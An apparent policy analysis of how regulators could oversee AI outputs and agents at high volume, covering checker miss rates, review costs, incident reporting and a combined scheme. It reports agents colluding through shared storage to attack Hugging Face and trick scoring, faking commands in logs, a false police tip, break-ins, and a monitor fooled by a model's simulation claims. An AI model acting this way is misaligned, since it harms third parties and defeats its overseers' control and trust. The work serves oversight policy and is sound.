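Suppose a system produces 1,000 harmful outputs, and copies of the same model check them. The model never recognises 50 of them as harmful, and each check misses a random 10% of the rest. One check lets through 145 harmful outputs, two let through about 60, and three let through about 51. Further checks by the same model will never bring the number below 50. A checker from another company may do better, but models trained on much the same text can miss the same harmful outputs even if different companies built them.

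In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A person who knew what the user wanted might have caught these errors. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the checker so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes.

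### What a billion checks would cost

Public figures for the cost of automated review are vague. Anthropic says that its check uses "a small number of extra tokens" (the pieces of text that a model processes) for each action, and it has stopped charging most subscribers for them. For illustration, suppose the first stage costs a hundredth of a cent, the second costs a tenth of a cent, and a two-minute human review costs 50 cents. Suppose also that a billion outputs include 1,000 harmful ones, and that the check has the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured for its coding agent:

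| Method | Hours of human review | Total cost | Harmful outputs that a person sees or the check flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads every output | 33 million | $500 million | 1,000 |
| A person reads a random 3% | 1 million | $15 million | About 30 |
| The check blocks whatever it flags | 0 | $185,000 | 830 |
| A person reads whatever the check flags | 133,000 | $2.2 million | 830 |

Human review costs 50 cents per output, and automated review costs about a fiftieth of a cent. If the average harmful output does $10,000 of harm, the 1,000 harmful outputs do $10 million. Having people read every output would cost 50 times that amount, while the automated check could prevent most of the harm for less than 2% of it. If the average harm is only $100, the total is $100,000, and even the automated check costs more than it saves. The random sample is meant to measure the error rate and is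 a poor way to prevent harm at any of these values.

False alarms also become a problem at this volume. A rate of 0.4% means 4 million false alarms, or about 4,800 for each real one. A person reviewing the alarms would see a harmful output about once a month instead of once in 17 years, but could still fall into the habit of dismissing alarms. If the operator lets the check block outputs without human review, 4 million harmless outputs never reach their users. A coding agent can usually try another approach, but a chatbot's user may just get no answer.

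### Duties an operator could meet

Having a person review every output would take about 17,000 full-time reviewers for a billion outputs a year, and about 17 million for the 20 billion messages a week that Hilbert reports for ChatGPT. A legal duty to do this is realistic only for narrow classes of output, such as the biometric matches that two people must confirm under the AI Act. If a law imposed it more widely, operators would probably comply by having people click "approve" without checking the output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

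At a billion outputs, an operator can verify a cap of 100 harmful outputs a year if it can afford 500 reviewers who miss very little. At ChatGPT's volume, it would need about half a million reviewers. An automated check cannot simply replace them, because nobody can count the harmful outputs it misses. If the check flags 830 harmful outputs, the system produced 1,000 at a miss rate of 17%, but nearly 4,400 at 81%, the miss rate in the ambiguous tasks.

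A large operator can easily prove that its error rate is below a set maximum, provided the maximum is not too low. Checking 30,000 outputs costs $15,000. The small hospital from the earlier example, with 300 discharge drafts a month, would take more than eight years to produce that many. It would have to rely on its vendor's figures or pool its results with other hospitals.

A large operator could also run an automated check on every output and show how well the check works. Testing it on a thousand examples known to be harmful would measure the share it misses to within two or three percentage points, however much the system produces. The regulator, or someone else independent of the operator, should choose the examples and keep them secret, because an operator could otherwise pick easy ones or train its check to recognise them.

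Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers study many outputs and redesign the system. People can do systemic oversight even when a system produces a billion outputs, because they can work from samples, complaints and alarms from automated checks. Real-time oversight at that volume has to be mostly automatic, with people handling only the decisions that are few and serious enough to get their full attention.

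## What follows for AI agents that act at high volume

A chatbot that states the wrong dose of paracetamol for a child does harm only if a parent follows its advice, and some parents check the bottle first. An agent can send a message, pay a bill or delete a file before anyone checks what it has done, so a larger share of its errors will do harm.

Operators can restore the check by limiting what an agent may do. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest letting a customer service system draft an explanation of a refund but requiring separate verification before it issues the refund. Most of the system's output then needs very little supervision.

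One task can contain hundreds of actions. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of going wrong, a task with 200 actions has an 18% chance of at least one error. An agent may also keep trying after a safeguard stops it. If a check blocks 90% of attempts at a forbidden action and is equally likely to miss each one, an agent that tries ten different ways has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Ending the task after the first blocked attempt would cut that to 10%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that does this in the company's own tests. When it detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

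Drugs differ from agents in another way. One patient's tablets have no effect on another's, but copies of an agent can influence each other.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to break into a piece of software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, through a storage system that they all used to install software. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

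The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, or roughly nine a minute. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The most common motive for joining the attack, according to the agents' written reasoning, was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it.

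Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. One found a way to get files from Hugging Face's servers, and within hours hundreds of others were using the same method. Another sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

Tests on one agent at a time would not have predicted this. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, and 3% of the agents running at the same time would join. With 1,000 agents, there is about a 10% chance that a board appears, and it would attract 30 agents, for an average of about three participants. With 10,000 agents, the chance is 63% and the board would attract 300, for an average of about 190. Ten times as many agents produce more than 60 times as many participants. If the same 10,000 agents ran one after another with no way to leave messages, none would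 participate, so an annual total is a poor measure of this risk.

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that activity peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had an internal alert on 19 July and found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

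The evidence was also hard to read. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record by appearing to run one command while running another. All the fakes they found were small, and they saw no agent successfully edit the original logs afterwards. Still, a law that relies on logs would have to require logs that the agents cannot alter.

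### A false tip to the police

The incidents Anthropic has disclosed involved agents working alone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites. In some cases Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and in others it bypassed a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

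In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that had a form for sending tips to the police. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

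Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after Claude sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company told the police nine days after finding the tip, and that the police then found it among the site's spam. They called the delay unacceptable. Yet Anthropic would have met a 15-day deadline like the one in the AI Act, because such deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware of an incident.

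### What to count

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models shows how much a rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth among transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and reports finding no others as severe. The resulting rate, one incident per 120 million transcripts, is about 2,600 times lower than the first, but only because most of the added transcripts came from work in which a break-in was very unlikely.

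At the other extreme, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs (21%) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had a hacking challenge, internet access and none of the usual cyber safeguards. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how an agent that books flights would behave.

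Regulators could count at least four things, and each can mislead:

| Unit | What it hides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | How much the agent does in each | A 34-hour hacking test counts the same as a ten-second search |
| Actions | How many actions the agent needs | An agent that takes 200 actions to book a trip looks ten times safer than one that takes 20, if they harm equally many customers |
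| Running time | How fast the agent works | Doubling an agent's speed doubles its hourly rate of harm, with no change in harm per task |
| People affected | Attempts that failed by luck | The false tip went to spam, so it misled no detective |

Counting actions would also be easy to exploit, since an operator could lower its error rate by making its agents read more files. A better unit for most purposes is the consequential action, meaning one that sends, pays, publishes, deletes or otherwise changes something outside the agent's own workspace. If booking a trip takes 200 actions and only three are consequential, only those three count, so adding harmless actions wouldn't lower the error rate. The operator would have to report each type of consequential action separately, because a wrong payment and a misdirected email do very different amounts of harm.

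This count also has gaps, because an operator could combine a hundred payments into one action. Regulators would also need to know how many people or accounts each action reached, and how many agents were running at once, since the message board depended on that number. The unit hardly matters for a grave event. The attack on Hugging Face would deserve a report whether it was counted as one incident, 700 agents or 17,600 recovered actions.

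### What each position would have required

If the duty applied to each action, OpenAI would have owed Hugging Face reasonable care over every attempt to enter its systems. The most practical way to provide that care would have been an automatic check that blocked such attempts. The check might have missed the posts on the message board, because agents could post there with the same permissions they needed to install software, and many of the messages would have looked harmless on their own. The false tip is an easier case because it was a single action on one form, and almost anyone who read it first would have stopped it.

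A duty attached to each deployment would have applied earlier if the law treated an internal test as a deployment. OpenAI would have had to confirm that its agents were isolated and appoint someone with the authority to stop them. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the longer report, notes that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. A duty to monitor for faults and correct them might therefore have prevented the July attack. Anthropic would have had to consider what Claude might do on a random page with a form, which its instructions did not cover.

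A duty based on expected total harm would have depended on estimates made before July. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, but if it had based its estimate on the harm single agents did in earlier tests, it would probably have concluded that the danger was small. The calculation is simpler for Anthropic's test. If blocking form submissions cost $500 to set up, and one page in 10,000 led to a false report that wasted $500 of police time, the block would save five cents a page on average and pay for itself after 10,000 pages.

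A duty based on capability would have covered the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face, even though it had no public users. It might have required OpenAI to test the model's hacking ability under much stricter containment. But it would probably have missed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the frontier. A duty placed on the developer would have covered both models, because Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier companies whichever model they are testing.

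### Why the EU definition fits poorly

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Its definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the research institute LawAI, finds that only harm to property plausibly fits the attack on Hugging Face. Even that fit is doubtful, because "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

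The mismatch arose because legislators drafted the Act's definition for AI systems with a particular use, then added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, without adapting the definition. The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights, including by the model itself. LawAI argues that this should include attacks *by* a model as well as on one. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so its interpretation matters.

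The other difficulty is that an internal model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, carried out most of the attack. The Act's rules for models apply most clearly to those on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part, which gives a firmer basis for requiring a report. But Greenblatt puts Sol's share at roughly 5% of the activity, so OpenAI's duty to report the attack may have depended on a model that played a very small part in it.

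OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The false police tip would not fit the definition either, because it caused no injury or damage.

### One service at three volumes

Suppose a company runs agents that handle orders and refunds for online shops. One action in a thousand goes slightly wrong and costs someone $1. One in 100,000 costs $1,000, and one in a billion causes a $10 million disaster, such as wiping a large customer's records. The small errors add 0.1 cents of expected harm to each action, and the two larger kinds add one cent each, for a total of 2.1 cents.

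| Actions | $1 errors | $1,000 errors | Chance of at least one disaster | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001% | $21 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | $21,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 10,000 | 63% | $21 million |

Of a thousand operators with a million actions each, about 999 will never have a disaster. Each of those 999 will record around $11,000 of harm, or 1.1 cents an action. Nearly half of the expected harm will be missing from their records, even if they keep them honestly.

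Three precautions are available, one for each level of harm:

| Precaution | Cost | What it halves | Saving per action | Worth buying from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 0.02 cents an action | $1 errors | 0.05 cents | The first action |
| Basic test | $2,000 once | $1,000 errors | 0.5 cents | 400,000 actions |
| Full safety programme | $500,000 once | Disasters | 0.5 cents | 100 million actions |

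Human review at 50 cents an action would cost far more than the 2.1 cents of harm it could prevent. The four positions would then require different things:

| The duty attaches to | 1,000 actions | 1 million actions | 1 billion actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | Check | Check | Check |
| Each deployment | Check and basic test | Check and basic test | Check and basic test |
| Expected total harm | Check | Check and basic test | All three |
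| Capability or developer | All three, or none | All three, or none | All three, or none |

The first row assumes that a court considers only the action before it, so the largest operator would have no duty to buy a $2,000 test that prevents $5 million in harm. The second row assumes that legislators put the basic test on the list for this use. That protects the largest operator's customers better, but it makes the smallest operator spend $2,000 to prevent part of $21 in harm.

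The last row depends on whether the model or its developer meets the trigger. Spending $502,000 on tests looks absurd for an operator with a thousand actions, but less so if the model's developer also supplies a thousand operators with a million actions each and can run the tests once for all of them.

The figures assume that one agent's failure has no effect on the others. If running many agents at once made a disaster ten times as likely per action, the largest operator should expect ten disasters instead of one. Its expected harm would rise from $21 million to $111 million.

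### A combined scheme

None of the four positions deals well with all three levels of harm, so legislators could give each level its own rule. One version would have four parts:

| Part | Who it covers | What regulators count | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum duty | Every operator | Nothing | The automatic check, tight limits on what agents may do, logs they cannot alter and a way to stop them |
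| Event reports | Every operator and developer | Single events | A disaster, or an escape that could have led to one |
| Rate monitoring | Operators with enough actions to reveal a trend | Consequential actions of each type | $1 and $1,000 errors |
| One-time precautions | Operators and developers above a series of volumes | Actions by all systems that share a model or an owner | The basic test at 400,000 actions and the full programme at 100 million |

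The second and third parts follow drug regulators, who want a report of a single case when that case is informative on its own and a pooled comparison when it isn't. Abbas and colleagues propose a similar division for operators. They would put a price on common failures, such as mistaken refunds, and weigh it against the system's benefits. For severe failures, they would set a maximum probability that an operator could not exceed, however much money it saved elsewhere.

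A limit on the chance of disaster per action lets the total risk grow with the number of actions. If the limit is one disaster in a billion actions, it allows an average of ten disasters in ten billion. The limit should therefore apply to the whole operation, so that an operator whose agents take ten times as many actions has to make each action ten times less likely to cause a disaster.

Event reports would work best if they were required even when no one is harmed. LawAI recommends this for California's frontier AI law, proposing that developers report whenever a model gets around their controls or carries out a cyberattack. Regulators can observe such events, but a developer can argue for months about whether one "materially increased" catastrophic risk. LawAI would also apply the duty to developers instead of individual models, so that companies had to report incidents involving their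 smaller and unreleased models.

Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report the RubyGems incident in May, and to report the message boards in training as soon as it knew of them. A regulator with those reports might have asked how well the July test isolated its agents. Anthropic probably would not have had to file an event report for the false tip, but the minimum duty would have required it to block submissions that the test did not need.

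### Where the scheme is weak

A company can report only the incidents it has found. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, and it overlooked a January break-in until August. It later searched 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for a second review by Claude. If each second review cost ten cents, that stage alone would have cost $920,000. LawAI recommends a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that companies gain nothing by not looking. But "reasonable" procedures would have to be much less extensive for an operator whose agents take only a thousand actions, and that operator's worst incidents might then go unnoticed.

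Monitors can also fail on the cases that matter most. Anthropic tested whether its new safeguards would have caught three of its four break-ins. The safeguards that block actions in real time reliably caught them. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying case, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the upload as posing no risk to anyone.

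The $1,000 errors are hard to fit into the scheme. The largest operator makes 10,000 of them in a billion actions. If it performed those actions in a year and had to report each error, it would send the regulator about 27 reports a day. If it reported only the rate, a family's $1,000 loss would appear only as part of that rate. Regulators would have to choose the amount at which a loss becomes grave, and any figure will seem arbitrary to somebody whose loss falls just below it.

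Nobody can verify the rate of disasters either. By the 3/p rule, showing that they happen less than once in a billion actions would take three billion actions without one. The threshold of 100 million for the full programme therefore depends on a guess about that rate.

Agents can also pass a threshold faster than a regulator can respond. Ten thousand agents that each take one action every ten seconds will reach a billion actions in less than 12 days. An operator that waited for its annual count would start the safety programme long after it was due. The law could instead apply the threshold to planned capacity, and require the precautions before the operator switches on enough agents to pass it.

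Steps based on volume would do nothing about dangerous work on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute ran its test 43 times, and the four break-ins that Anthropic found came from seven runs. No plausible volume threshold would have covered either organisation's tests, and monitoring a rate across so few runs would have come too late for the people already affected. Only the minimum duty could have prevented those incidents. That duty would have to be strict enough for an agent with hacking tools and an internet connection, yet cheap enough for a shop whose agent issues a dozen refunds a day. It would therefore probably have to depend on what the agent has permission to do.
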